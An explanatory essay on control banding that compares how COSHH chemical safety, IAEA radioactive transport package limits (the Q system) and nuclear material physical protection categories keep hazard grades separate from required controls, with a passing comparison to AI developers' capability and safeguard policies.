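# Control banding and the separation of hazard class from required controls in chemical, radiological and nuclear safety

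## Hazard, exposure and control as three separate questions

Control banding is a way to choose safety controls for dangerous chemicals without taking measurements. A workplace sorts the chemical into a broad band by the harm it can do, sorts the job into another band by how much of the chemical is likely to reach people, and looks up the controls in a table. Similarly, regulators of radioactive and nuclear material grade the material on one scale and its protection on another, and publish a rule that connects the two. Some AI developers now also rate their models' dangerous abilities and safeguards separately, so it is useful to know how the older rules work and how well they have worked.

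A solvent that boils below 50 °C and carries the warning "harmful if inhaled" is equally poisonous whether a chemist pours a few millilitres of it at a bench or a factory keeps a tonne of it, roughly a cubic metre, in an open vat. However, the concentration of vapour in the air differs. *COSHH essentials* (Control of Substances Hazardous to Health), the control banding guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), predicts that with ordinary ventilation, millilitres of such a liquid will produce roughly 5 to 50 parts per million of vapour, and cubic metres more than 500. HSE treats 5 to 50 parts per million as acceptable for a vapour with this warning, so good general ventilation is enough at the bench, but the vat needs a full enclosure.

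### The terms

*Hazard* is the potential to cause harm, and *risk* is the likelihood of harm in the actual circumstances of use. This wording comes from Doncaster Council, an English local authority, in its explanation of the COSHH rules for staff and the public. A *hazard class* grades the harm a thing could do by its nature, whatever controls surround it. Chemical labels in the European Union work this way. Slides from Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2025) describe the EU system as classifying substances by their intrinsic properties, not by risk.

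*Exposure potential* is how likely people are to come into contact with something, given how it is used. It can change while the hazard stays the same. For example, HSE's *How to carry out a COSHH risk assessment* advises lowering the temperature of a process, which reduces the amount of vapour given off but does not make the vapour any safer to breathe.

A *control tier* is one of several defined sets of protective measures, ranked by strictness. Each regime names its tiers differently. HSE uses "control approaches", and the nuclear sector uses "security levels" and "package types". A *two-axis scheme* grades hazard and controls separately and joins them by a stated rule.

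A hazard class should give no credit for controls, because otherwise adding a control could remove the requirement for it. Suppose a regulator graded a vat of solvent by its current risk. If the factory enclosed the vat, the risk and the grade would fall, and the new grade would no longer require the enclosure. Grading the solvent rather than the situation avoids this circularity, and the factory still gets credit for the enclosure in the record of its controls.

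With the three quantities apart, the strictness that a job needs comes down to a division:

required reduction = exposure expected without special controls ÷ exposure acceptable for that hazard

If workers would otherwise breathe 100 times the acceptable level of a vapour, the controls must remove 99% of it. If they would breathe twice the level, removing half is enough. HSE uses these two cases to explain how exposure benchmarks guide the choice of controls, and warns that the user should know how well founded the benchmark is. The required reduction is calculated from the benchmark, so it is only as reliable as the benchmark. HSE holds that present knowledge does not allow anyone to identify a level without significant risk for genetic damage, the cancers that follow from it, or allergy of the airways, and it refers substances with these effects to a specialist.

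### The graded approach

The *graded approach* is the principle that controls should be as strict as the risk warrants. It rules out the common habits of applying equally strict controls to everything and of applying the strictest controls to whatever caused the last scandal.

*Security of Radioactive Material in Use and Storage and of Associated Facilities*, a 2019 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, bases security measures on the potential consequences of a malicious act, the level of threat and how attractive the material is to an attacker. Material with the worst potential consequences gets the most security. The guide also asks states not to unduly limit the beneficial uses of radioactive material, especially in hospitals. Grading must therefore allow regulators to relax controls as well as tighten them. For example, they may lower the requirements for bulky contaminated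 parts of an old reactor, which nobody could remove without cranes and a lot of time.

In practice, regulators find it harder to relax controls than to tighten them, because they may have to explain an accident if they demand too little, whereas the burden of excessive controls is spread thinly and rarely makes the news. An explicit rule helps because regulators can cite it when they relax a control.

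### Prescriptive and performance rules

A control tier can take the form of a prescriptive rule or a performance rule. A *prescriptive rule* specifies what the operator must install, such as an extraction hood over the vat. A *performance rule* specifies the result, such as keeping the vapour below 50 parts per million, and lets the operator choose how to achieve it.

The IAEA guide compares prescriptive and performance rules for protecting radioactive material. Under both, the regulator specifies which material needs protection and how much protection is adequate. They differ in who chooses the measures and who sees the information about the threat. Under prescriptive rules, the regulator studies the threat, works out a set of measures that should generally suffice, and tells operators little about the threat. Under performance rules, the regulator shares the relevant threat information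 under strict confidentiality, the operator designs a system, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. A state may also combine the two.

Prescriptive and performance-based rules overlap in the IAEA's model. Prescriptive rules still have a goal, and the operator must implement the listed measures in a way that meets it. This requirement guards against a failure of prescriptive rules in which equipment is installed and passes inspection but doesn't work. Prescriptive rules also leave some choice of equipment. For example, a regulation can require an electronic intrusion alarm without naming the type of sensor.

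Performance rules have a different weakness, because they need a target that somebody can check. In chemical safety the usual target is an occupational exposure limit, the concentration in air that workers' exposure must not exceed. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Control banding guideline*, written for workplaces under Canadian federal regulation, notes that thousands of chemicals have no such limit and that setting one is slow and expensive. For a chemical that nobody has studied, there may not even be a proven way to sample the air. An employer who can't comply with "stay below the limit" for these reasons can still comply with "enclose the process".

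This case for control banding explains why the method gives workplaces prescribed controls even though its bands are based on performance targets, such as the 5 to 50 parts per million range above. The Canadian guideline acknowledges that a target range is much less specific than an exposure limit and protects workers less well, and that banding does not replace air sampling or expert advice.

### Three ways to join hazard to control

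The crudest way to connect the hazard and control scales is to merge them into a *single label*. Anthropic's AI safety levels did this in 2023, when one number stood for both how dangerous a model was and the safeguards around it. Such a label is easy to remember and announce, but it causes problems when the controls in place don't match the hazard. If "grade 3 solvent" means both "this toxic" and "fully enclosed", inspectors have no grade for an equally toxic solvent in an open vat, which is the situation they most need to identify. A bench chemist who wants to avoid the enclosure can do so only by arguing that the solvent is less toxic than everyone thinks, even if the disagreement is really about ventilation.

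A *fixed table* has separate scales for hazard and controls but matches them one to one, so each hazard class triggers its own controls without anyone assessing the particular case. EU chemicals law often works this way. The European Commission's *Fitness Check of the most relevant chemicals legislation (excluding REACH)* (2019) reviewed more than 40 laws other than REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, and gives cosmetics as its example. If a substance is classified as causing cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, the law automatically bans it from cosmetics, with narrow exceptions.

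Such a rule does take exposure into account, but legislators considered it once, in general terms, before they passed the law. People put cosmetics on their skin, so contact is certain. The European Commission lists other conditions under which EU law tends to work this way, including uses that spread a substance widely, uses where exposure is hard to control or monitor, products that reach children and other vulnerable groups, and substances with no identifiable safe level. In all of these, a case-by-case assessment would probably reach the same result each time.

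How far controls should follow automatically from hazard is politically disputed. ChemSec's *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026), from a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, defends automatic controls for the most harmful substances in widely used products. The group argues that regulators can assume risk by default in these cases and avoid a resource-intensive assessment. Opponents want exposure assessed in detail first, since managing it well might allow a valuable use to continue. Each position seems right for some cases, depending on whether regulators can predict exposure when they write the rule. ChemSec's argument is strong for a hand cream but much weaker for a sealed reactor in a chemical plant, where exposure depends on engineering that a legislator cannot foresee.

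A fixed table also shifts disputes to the hazard class. Because the class determines the required controls, people fight over it or simply fail to agree on it. The European Commission's *Findings of the Fitness Check of the most relevant chemicals legislation* (2019) reports that the EU's public inventory of classifications often holds several different entries for the same substance. Companies have a legal duty to make every effort to agree on one entry, but they often fail to agree. The European Chemicals Agency, which runs the inventory, had no legal basis for checking the quality of what they submitted.

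The remaining option is a *matrix or analysis* that accounts for exposure, or threat, as well as hazard. A matrix sorts these into bands, as COSHH Essentials does with the amount of a chemical and its tendency to get into the air, while a full analysis assesses each case individually. Either can lead to different controls for the bench and the vat. A single label or a fixed table can do so only if somebody writes the difference into the classes beforehand.

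This kind of accuracy takes time and data. The European Commission found that assessing substances one at a time generally works, but that the number of substances and the effort each one takes limit its efficiency. It also found that industry and public authorities do not always know all the uses of a hazardous chemical. An exposure assessment that misses a use may be wrong even if it appears rigorous.

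A matrix takes less work than a full analysis, but it reintroduces judgement through the choice of bands. HSE's scheme assigns a tonne of the solvent to containment. The table in the Canadian guideline, which sorts by hazard and amount but not volatility, gives local exhaust ventilation for the same hazard band and amount. HSE's underlying calculation also gave extraction, but HSE moved the result up a tier as a precaution. The two government schemes therefore differ on whether the vat needs an enclosure, even though they have a common origin. Employment and Social Development Canada concedes that different workplaces may choose different bands for the same chemical in the same process, which makes enforcement difficult.

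No joining rule is best by every criterion. A fixed table seems better when uses are similar and exposure is predictable, and a matrix seems better when the same hazard occurs in very different settings. The single label has few advantages other than brevity.

### When somebody means harm

The discussion so far has concerned accidents. A solvent evaporates at a rate that depends on its boiling point and temperature, and an occupational hygienist can measure the resulting exposure. The likelihood of theft or sabotage can't be worked out from physical properties in this way. For deliberate misuse, *threat* replaces exposure in the scheme, meaning people with some motive, some ability and some chance of getting at the material.

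The same hazard scale can work fairly well for both safety and security. The IAEA's security categories for radioactive sources use activity thresholds that specialists first developed for emergency planning, and the scenarios they considered included malicious ones. An unshielded source injures people in much the same way whether it was lost or stolen.

Threat, the other axis, can rise overnight while the material, the building and the locks stay the same, so the IAEA guide lets regulators raise a security level or require temporary extra measures in response. Threat assessment relies on intelligence rather than instrument readings, and states keep much of that intelligence secret, so an outsider can often see which controls a regulator chose but cannot check the reasoning.

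In security, controls also act on the threat itself. Ventilation does not change how fast a solvent evaporates, but a visible guard may persuade a thief not to attempt a theft or to choose a less well protected target. The IAEA calls the first effect deterrence and wants security systems to produce it, but the guide sets no deterrence goals for its security levels, on the ground that deterrence is difficult to measure. The simple division used in the vat example has no real counterpart here, and regulators who deal with adversaries have had to find other ways to decide how much protection is enough.

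### The regimes compared

The table lists the regimes in the order the following sections discuss them. Several are hybrids. For instance, the security levels for radioactive sources start from a fixed table but allow adjustment for circumstances, including threat.

| Regime | Hazard scale | Control scale | Joining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport packages | Activity of the contents, relative to the A1 or A2 limit for each radionuclide | Package types of increasing strength | Fixed limit: a Type A package up to A1 or A2, a stronger one above |
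| Nuclear material | Category I, II or III, by type, quantity, enrichment and irradiation | Physical protection measures for each category | Fixed table, with a possible reduction for highly radioactive irradiated material |
| US Department of Energy | Attractiveness level A to E | Protection requirements for Categories I to IV | Matrix of attractiveness and quantity |
| COSHH Essentials | Hazard group A to E | Four control approaches | Matrix that adds amount and dustiness or volatility |
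| Radioactive sources | Category 1 to 5, from activity divided by the D value | Security levels A to C; general safety rules for Categories 4 and 5 | Fixed table by default, with adjustments |
| Design basis threat | Consequences of theft or sabotage, often through the material's category | Performance of the whole protection system | Analysis against an official description of the adversary |
| AI developers' policies | Capability thresholds | Sets of safeguards | Each developer's own policy |

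## Transport packages and their activity limits, from 1961

Radioactive material travels by road, rail, sea and air, often alongside ordinary cargo and near people who don't know it is there. The IAEA's transport regulations therefore rely mainly on the package for safety. They limit how much activity each type of package may hold, and larger amounts need a stronger type. *Activity* is the number of atoms that decay each second. One becquerel is one decay per second, and a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion becquerels.

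The limit differs between radionuclides, the radioactive forms of elements, because some can do far more harm per becquerel than others. Under the 2018 edition of the regulations, an ordinary Type A package may hold up to 40 TBq of tritium but only 0.001 TBq of loose americium-241.

### From broad groups to individual limits

The first edition, in 1961, sorted radionuclides into three groups by *radiotoxicity*, the harm they do once inside the body. The 1964 edition had eight groups and the 1967 edition seven, according to *Update of the Q System to Derive the A1/A2 Basic Values* (Louis, 2024), the report of a working group that reviewed the limits for the IAEA. A group's limit must be safe for its most dangerous member, so it is too strict for the rest. Radiotoxicity is also a poor guide to the danger of a sealed source, which can irradiate a bystander even though nobody can inhale it.

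The 1973 edition gave each radionuclide its own two limits. *A1* applies to material that cannot disperse, and *A2* applies to everything else. The 1985 edition kept both limits and introduced a fuller method of calculating them, the *Q system* (Q for "quantity"). The IAEA recalculated the values in 1996 and then did not change them for almost thirty years.

The newest edition, SSR-6 (Rev. 2), came out in December 2025. It changes many A1 and A2 values and allows ten years for the switch, according to the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body, in *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025). The 2018 values will therefore remain in use for some time. *Introduction to the International Atomic Energy Agency's Regulations for the Safe Transport* (Giantelli, 2025), a presentation from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that the United States was still aligning its rules with the 2018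 edition in August 2025. The 2022 version of the IAEA's companion guide, SSG-26, explains the 2018 edition, and work on a successor was continuing in 2026.

### How the Q system sets a limit

The Q system calculates how much activity a Type A package could hold without giving a person exposed after a severe accident more than a reference dose. It assumes that the package loses its shielding and releases some or all of its contents, and that the person spends 30 minutes either standing a metre away or breathing the air in a 300 m³ storeroom.

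The two main reference doses are 50 millisieverts (mSv) of *effective dose*, which expresses the overall risk to the body, and 500 mSv to the skin. The first was the annual limit for radiation workers when the IAEA devised the system. In its original explanation, the IAEA accepted the same dose for a member of the public, reasoning that such an accident would happen to a person at most once in a lifetime.

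For each way in which radiation could reach the person, the calculation is a division:

Q = reference dose ÷ dose that each terabecquerel would give by that route

The routes are as follows.

- **QA**: gamma rays and X-rays from outside the body, at 1 m for 30 minutes.
- **QB**: beta radiation on the skin, at the same distance and for the same time, with a thin layer of metal or debris still in the way.
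- **QC**: inhalation. Between 0.1% and 1% of the contents become airborne, and the person breathes in a small part of that, so the system assumes that one millionth of the contents enters the body.
- **QD**: contaminated skin. One per cent of the contents spreads over a square metre, a tenth of that level gets onto the person's hands, and they wash within five hours. This route also covers swallowing what is on the hands.
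- **QE**: immersion in a radioactive noble gas such as krypton, all of which escapes.

A1 is the lower of QA and QB, because material that cannot disperse can only irradiate people from outside. A2 is the lowest of all the Q values. The IAEA rounds both to one significant figure and caps them at 40 TBq.

To qualify for A1, the material must be *special form*, meaning either a solid that does not disperse or a sealed capsule that has passed its own tests. The capsule tests include a 9 m drop, a blow from a steel bar and ten minutes at 800 °C.

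### One terabecquerel of caesium-137

Caesium-137, which is common in industrial gauges and older medical devices, shows how much the form of the material matters. The table uses the Q values that Louis calculates with current data, and its last column scales the reference dose to a package holding 1 TBq.

| Route | Activity that gives the reference dose | Dose from 1 TBq |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma and other penetrating radiation (QA) | 1.9 TBq | 26 mSv |
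| Radiation on the skin from 1 m (QB) | 8.3 TBq | 60 mSv to the skin |
| Inhalation (QC) | 0.52 TBq | 96 mSv |
| Contaminated skin (QD) | 0.69 TBq | 725 mSv to the skin |
| Swallowing (QD) | 3.6 TBq | 14 mSv |

If the caesium is in a special form capsule, only the first two rows apply. The lower of their values is 1.9 TBq, which rounds to an A1 of 2 TBq. One terabecquerel is half that limit, so the capsule can go in a Type A package.

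For loose powder every row applies, and inhalation gives the lowest value, 0.52 TBq. The working group accordingly proposed an A2 of 0.5 TBq, slightly below the 0.6 TBq of the 2018 edition. One terabecquerel exceeds either figure and needs a Type B package. (For a mixture of radionuclides, the shipper adds up each one's share of its own limit.)

A1 and A2 follow the principle that a hazard grade should give no credit for controls, at least for the package, because the calculation assumes that the package has failed. The capsule is also a protective measure, but it counts as part of the contents. This works because the capsule has to pass its own tests and stays with the source. A sturdier box around loose powder would not raise the limit from A2 to A1.

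The A values are based on one exposure scenario, with a fixed distance, time and fraction inhaled, so they too are not a pure measure of hazard. Because the scenario is fixed, shippers can use a simple table and never have to estimate how a particular crash might unfold. The D values used to categorise radioactive sources come from similar scenarios with different dose targets.

### How sound the numbers are

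Some of the limits are less well justified than they appear from the formulas. The 40 TBq cap comes from a limit of 1,000 curies (an older unit) that the 1973 system adopted as a precaution against secondary X-rays. The IAEA kept the cap in the 1990s, although it recognised that it was arbitrary. The working group tried to reproduce the existing A1 values of 15 radionuclides whose limits were due to fall markedly, and failed for seven.

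Alpha particles cannot get out of a sealed capsule, so the usual external dose calculation gives very high limits for sealed alpha emitters. The 1973 system instead set A1 at 1,000 times the inhalation limit. The 1985 system raised the factor to 10,000, partly because special form shipments had a good safety record. This used the success of the controls to justify a lower hazard rating, which is circular because the good record may have depended on the stricter limit. The working group dropped the factor and calculated the neutrons and gamma rays that such sources can emit.

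The Q system also simplifies by treating each exposure route separately and basing the limit on the worst one, although a person beside a burst package could inhale powder, get it on their hands and receive gamma radiation at the same time. The IAEA's guidance stated that adding the routes together would matter for relatively few radionuclides. The working group checked this and found significant effects on A2, but its proposed values still do not add the doses together.

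Giantelli reports that the recalculation still changed about 44% of A1 values and 54% of A2 values. Most of the changes relaxed a limit, with 35% of A1 values and 35% of A2 values going up. For ten radionuclides, though, the old values had underestimated doses by more than a factor of ten.

Bismuth-212 is the most extreme case in the working group's table, with its proposed A2 falling from 0.6 TBq to 0.001 TBq. The old method counted only beta radiation in the dose to contaminated skin. Alpha particles usually have little effect on skin because they stop in its outermost layer. But bismuth-212 decays into a form of polonium whose alpha particles have enough energy to reach the living cells underneath.

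The proposed limits are much lower for several radionuclides useful in targeted alpha therapy, a newer cancer treatment that delivers alpha emitters to a tumour. Australia and Canada warned that the changes could hold back these treatments, and Canada and the United States asked the IAEA to leave some A2 values unchanged. The argument against exempting these radionuclides was that the limits are supposed to represent equal harm, and a limit known to be wrong no longer does. Louis also asks regulators not to adopt only the convenient new values, such as those that went up.

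The working group suggested a transition of up to five years, partly so that manufacturers could develop small Type B packages for hospitals, but the published edition allows ten years. A long transition seems a better answer to the medical objection than an incorrect limit in the table, although shippers may still use limits during those ten years that the IAEA's own experts consider too high.

### The package types and their tests

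The regulations define five broad types of package. Their tests simulate routine handling for the weaker types and severe accidents for the stronger ones.

| Package | What it may carry | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Excepted | Very small amounts, such as a thousandth of A2 for a loose solid | No drop or fire test; general design rules and a very low dose rate at the surface |
| Industrial (three grades) | Material with low activity per gram, and objects with contaminated surfaces | None for the lowest grade; drop and stacking for the middle grade; much the same as Type A for the highest |
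| Type A | Up to A1 in special form, or up to A2 otherwise | An hour of simulated heavy rain; a drop of up to 1.2 m; a load of five times its own weight for 24 hours; a 6 kg steel bar dropped on it from 1 m |
| Type B | More than A1 or A2, within the limits of its certificate | The Type A tests; a 9 m drop; a 1 m drop onto a steel bar; 30 minutes in a fire at 800 °C; immersion under 15 m of water for 8 hours |
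| Type C | The largest amounts sent by air | Impact at 90 metres per second; an hour in a fire at 800 °C; puncture and crushing; immersion under 200 m of water for an hour |

An industrial package can look weak for what it holds because its activity limit applies to each gram of material. A drum of contaminated soil may therefore contain more than A2 in total. For ordinary solids the limit is one ten-thousandth of A2 per gram. At that concentration, a person would have to inhale 10 milligrams of dust to take in a millionth of A2, the same intake that the Q system allows from a burst Type A package.

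A Type A package must survive rain, stacking and a fall from a lorry without losing its contents or letting the dose rate at its surface rise by more than 20%. It is not designed to survive a serious crash, so the Q system assumes that it will fail in one.

A Type B package must survive a severe accident. The 9 m drop test is harsher than its impact speed of about 48 km/h suggests, because the target is a steel plate on a massive concrete block that does not give way, so the package absorbs practically all the energy. In a real motorway or railway collision, the vehicle, the ground or the other vehicle would crumple and absorb much of it. The test sequence adds to the severity because the same package goes into the fire after it has fallen 9 m and landed on the bar.

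Packages holding more than 100,000 times A2 must also withstand immersion under 200 m of water for an hour. A light package with a large amount of dispersible material must pass a crush test, in which a 500 kg steel plate falls on it from 9 m. This is because a light package may be more at risk from heavy cargo landing on it than from its own fall.

After the accident tests, a Type B package may leak no more than A2 in a week. In normal transport, the limit is a millionth of A2 per hour. The regulations use A2 twice, first to decide which package the contents need and then to set how much that package may leak. If a radionuclide's A2 is reduced tenfold, the permitted leak also falls tenfold.

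Reusing the A2 values saves effort, but a correction to them changes every rule that uses them. Transport security rules apply extra measures to many radionuclides above 3,000 times A2, and Louis points out that these thresholds also change with the new values. The change may be sensible, but it comes from calculations about an accident and doesn't reflect whether anyone would want to steal the material.

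Loose material with an activity above 3,000 times A2 needs a Type C package for air transport. For caesium-137, that threshold is 1,800 TBq under the 2018 values. Smaller amounts can fly in a Type B package, even though its 9 m drop test is much less severe than the 324 km/h impact test for Type C. The regulations therefore allow some risk of a breach in an air crash for contents below the threshold.

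### Whether the package is certified separately from its contents

With Type A packages, one party can assess the box and another can grade the contents, and a shipper can combine the two more or less freely. A manufacturer can test one design and sell it to hospitals, universities and factories. For most contents, no government has to approve the design, but the manufacturer and the shipper must be able to show that it complies. The shipper then checks the activity of each load against A1 or A2.

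Even for Type A, the separation is incomplete. A package for liquids or gases usually has to pass a 9 m drop and a harder penetration test, because a liquid could leak through a crack too small to release a solid. The shielding must also suit the load. Using the caesium figures above, a bare 1 TBq capsule gives about 53 mSv per hour at 1 m. The usual limit for a package travelling with other cargo is 0.1 mSv per hour at that distance, so the shielding must reduce the dose rate by a factor of more than 500. That takes several centimetres of lead, so a thin-walled Type A box could pass every drop test and still be illegal for this source.

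A national authority must approve each Type B package design, and the approval certificate lists the permitted contents, including the radionuclides, their maximum activity and their physical and chemical form. Type B packages have no general activity limit equivalent to A1 or A2, so the certificate sets the limit except where the air transport threshold applies.

The authority can't judge a package without knowing what is in it, so it approves the package together with a set of contents. A strong source heats its own package, so a seal that survives the fire test with one load could fail with a hotter one. Radiation can break down water or plastic inside the package and release gas, which raises the pressure. Lead that stops gamma rays does little against neutrons.

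Sometimes the contents change the performance standard. Krypton-85 has a higher leak limit, ten times A2, because it disperses as a gas and the body does not absorb it. The 2025 edition also adds an option for bulky waste that has low activity per gram but gives off too much radiation for an industrial package. WNTI says shippers may now send such waste in a form of Type B package with some test requirements relaxed. The industry raised the problem with the IAEA in 1994.

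The two scales are still set separately. A radionuclide's A2 does not depend on who built the package, and the drop test is from 9 m whatever the package contains. An authority can therefore correct one scale without rewriting the other, as the IAEA did in 2025. Above the Type A limit, however, deciding whether a package is safe enough means assessing it together with its particular load.

### How Type B packages have performed

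According to an IAEA notice reproduced in Certifico's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material / IAEA Ed. 2025* (2026), millions of shipments are made each day, and no transport incident in more than 60 years has caused a significant radiological hazard to people or the environment. The record is encouraging, but the notice does not define "significant" or separate the results by package type. Most shipments hold small amounts and are never in an accident, so the overall record provides little evidence of how a Type B package performs in a severe accident.

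Full-scale crash tests give more direct evidence. In 1977 and 1978 Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran lorries carrying casks for spent nuclear fuel into a concrete wall, and drove a locomotive into another cask on a trailer. The casks suffered mostly superficial damage. In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed an unmanned train into a spent fuel flask at about 160 km/h, and the flask lost almost none of its internal pressure.

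These crashes support the view that the 9 m drop onto an unyielding target is at least as severe as many faster collisions. But the sample is small, and all the crashes involved fuel casks weighing tens of tonnes. They are much weaker evidence about Type B packages that two people can lift, such as those that carry industrial radiography sources.

The drop and fire tests were done on correctly assembled packages. In 2002 a British company moved a cobalt-60 source some 200 km by road, from a hospital in Leeds to the Sellafield nuclear site, in a heavily shielded container with one of its shielding plugs missing. A narrow beam of intense radiation escaped throughout the journey. It happened to point at the ground, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Drop and fire tests could not have revealed the fault, because the design was sound and the mistake was made during loading.

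## Nuclear material categories and the self-protecting radiation threshold, from 1972

*Physical protection* means using guards, fences, alarms and checks on who may enter to protect nuclear material, mainly from theft. In the 1989 edition of its recommendations, *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, the IAEA warned that a technically competent group might build a nuclear explosive from stolen plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233.

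The IAEA sorts nuclear material into Categories I, II and III and recommends protective measures for each. The scheme is mostly a fixed table, but very radioactive material may drop a category, on the theory that its radiation will keep thieves away. Specialists have disputed this exception since the 1970s, and some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the US regulator.

### From advice to law

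The IAEA published its first recommendations in 1972, after its Director General convened a panel of experts. It reissued them in 1975 as an information circular, INFCIRC/225, and has revised the circular five times, most recently in 2011 (Revision 5).

The circular is not legally binding, but the categories gained legal force through *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1980), which opened for signature on 3 March 1980 and came into force in February 1987. The original treaty deals mainly with international transport. In 2005 its members agreed to extend it to sabotage and to material used, stored and moved within a country, but the change took effect only on 8 May 2016, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021).

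Governments also write the circular into their trade agreements. Everton, Bayer and Carlson (2010), who worked for Australia's nuclear safeguards office, explain in *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* that all of Australia's agreements to supply uranium require the parties to apply the circular. As of January 2025, US export rules (reproduced by FindLaw) require protection in the receiving country to be at least comparable to Revision 5 of the circular.

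So many agreements rely on this one document that changing the categories would have wide effects, which may be why they have hardly changed. In 1989 several states wanted the IAEA to review the table as soon as possible, but its main quantities are the same in Revision 5 as they were then.

### The category table

Uranium as mined contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors run on. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium with 20% or more is *highly enriched*. Plutonium and uranium-233 hardly occur in nature, but reactors produce them from uranium and thorium, respectively.

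The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduces the Revision 5 categories in its *Appendix M to Part 110*. The table below gives them for unirradiated material. The amounts in the uranium-235 rows are the weight of the uranium-235 alone, not the total weight of the uranium.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Between 500 g and 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
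| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Between 500 g and 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Between 1 kg and 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Between 1 kg and 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The IAEA asks only for prudent management of smaller amounts and of natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Its categories exclude plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238.

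A category combines the quality of a material with its quantity, so 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium are both Category II. An inspector who knows only the category can't tell a small amount of a very dangerous material from a larger amount of a less dangerous one. The US Department of Energy uses attractiveness levels to rate quality separately from quantity.

Irradiated fuel has its own row in the table. Fuel made from natural uranium, depleted uranium, thorium or uranium enriched to less than 10% is no higher than Category III when fresh, but rises to Category II after use. This includes ordinary power reactor fuel, which by then contains plutonium. The IAEA chose Category II with international transport in mind and lets states assign a different category domestically.

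### The protection required at each category

The Convention sets minimum measures for international transport and for storage along the way. The NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* reproduces them word for word, and the table summarises them.

| Category | Storage | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| III | An area with controlled access | Sender, receiver and carrier agree in advance on when, where and how responsibility passes between them |
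| II | An area under constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, inside a barrier with few entrances, or equivalent protection | The same as Category III |
| I | As for Category II, with access only for people whose trustworthiness somebody has checked, and guards in close contact with response forces | As for Category II, with escorts who keep constant watch and stay in close contact with response forces |

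INFCIRC/225 adds detail for material that stays in one place. The 1989 edition already confined Category I material to an inner area, with badges for everyone who entered the surrounding protected area. Everton and colleagues report that Revision 5 added an outer zone, the *limited access area*, and put much more weight on testing whether the whole system works. For Category I, it suggests *force-on-force exercises*, in which a mock attacking team tries to get past the guards.

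In the United States, a Category I site must be able to stop the attackers that the government specifies in its *design basis threat*. A Category II site only has to detect a theft and help the authorities recover the material. In *A Reevaluation of Physical Protection Standards for Irradiated HEU Fuel*, written in 2002 for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group, Lyman and Kuperman trace this difference to the NRC's belief that thieves would need several Category II thefts to collect enough material, and that an alarm after the first would put the other sites on guard. They argue that the coordinated attacks of 11 September 2001 disproved this assumption.

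A site that moves up or down one category may have to change its whole approach to security, which is why the exception for radioactive material has caused so much argument.

### How radiation lowers the category

Fuel that has been in a reactor gives off intense gamma radiation. The *self-protecting threshold* is an unshielded dose rate of 1 gray per hour at a distance of 1 metre. The gray (Gy) is a unit for the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, and for gamma rays one gray corresponds to one sievert. About 19 bare capsules of caesium-137, each of 1 TBq, would together reach the threshold.

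Under Revision 5, material that has been in a reactor still counts as unirradiated if its dose rate is at or below the threshold. A state may treat fuel that was Category I or II when fresh as one category lower, but only while its dose rate stays above the threshold. This reduction does not apply to the ordinary power reactor fuel that has its own row in the table.

Suppose a research reactor receives fuel containing 6 kg of highly enriched uranium-235. The fresh fuel is Category I because it contains more than 5 kg. After use in the reactor, its dose rate is 1.5 Gy per hour at 1 m, and the state allows the operator to protect it as Category II. The operator then puts it into storage. If nearly all the remaining radiation comes from caesium-137, which loses half its activity every 30 years, the dose rate will fall to 1 Gy per hour in about 18 years.

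| Stage | Dose rate at 1 m | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh fuel | Far below 1 Gy per hour | I |
| Placed in storage | 1.5 Gy per hour | II, if the state allows it |
| About 18 years later | 1 Gy per hour | I again |

Once its dose rate falls below the threshold, the fuel returns to Category I if it still contains more than 5 kg of uranium-235. The operator then needs stricter guards and barriers, even though the fuel has not moved and is less dangerous to stand beside. Pond and Matos (1996), in *Photon Dose Rates from Spent Fuel Assemblies with Relation to Self-Protection*, calculated how the dose rate of typical research reactor fuel falls over 20 years of decay. An operator can use their results to estimate how long an assembly will stay above the threshold, given how much fuel it has burned and at what power.

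Power reactor fuel is far more radioactive, but it too eventually falls below the threshold. Durán, Garrett and Garrett extended older calculations in *Used Fuel Storage Security*, a 2010 paper from two US national laboratories, and found that this takes 100 to 150 years, depending on the type of fuel. Their newer calculations gave lower dose rates, and in the slides presented with the paper, Durán and colleagues estimated that the fuel would fall below the threshold after about 70 years. US planners were by then considering storage for as long as 300 years, so on either estimate the fuel would be below the threshold for at least half of that time.

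### Three explanations for one number

The figure is older than the IAEA's recommendations. A US rule of April 1969 exempted material from most protection requirements if its dose rate at 3 feet was above 100 rem per hour, which is almost exactly the same level. Ten years later, the NRC's commissioners asked their staff where the number had come from and whether it was still valid.

Harold Denton, who ran the NRC office responsible for reactors, explained the purpose of the dose threshold in *Report on the Self-Protection Criterion*. His staff had asked colleagues about the original rule and learned that the dose was supposed to frighten a thief away rather than disable one. The rule's drafters had pictured a single, rather unsophisticated thief who would not want to be irradiated.

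In a 1982 study quoted by Lyman and Kuperman, Los Alamos National Laboratory interpreted the threshold differently, stating that it was apparently meant to give thieves a dose too high for them to finish removing the fuel.

The Department of Energy had another explanation. According to Durán and colleagues, it started from a dose of 3.5 Gy, which specialists then expected to kill half of the people exposed. Material that delivered this dose within three hours counted as highly radioactive:

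3.5 Gy ÷ 3 hours ≈ 1.2 Gy per hour, rounded to 1

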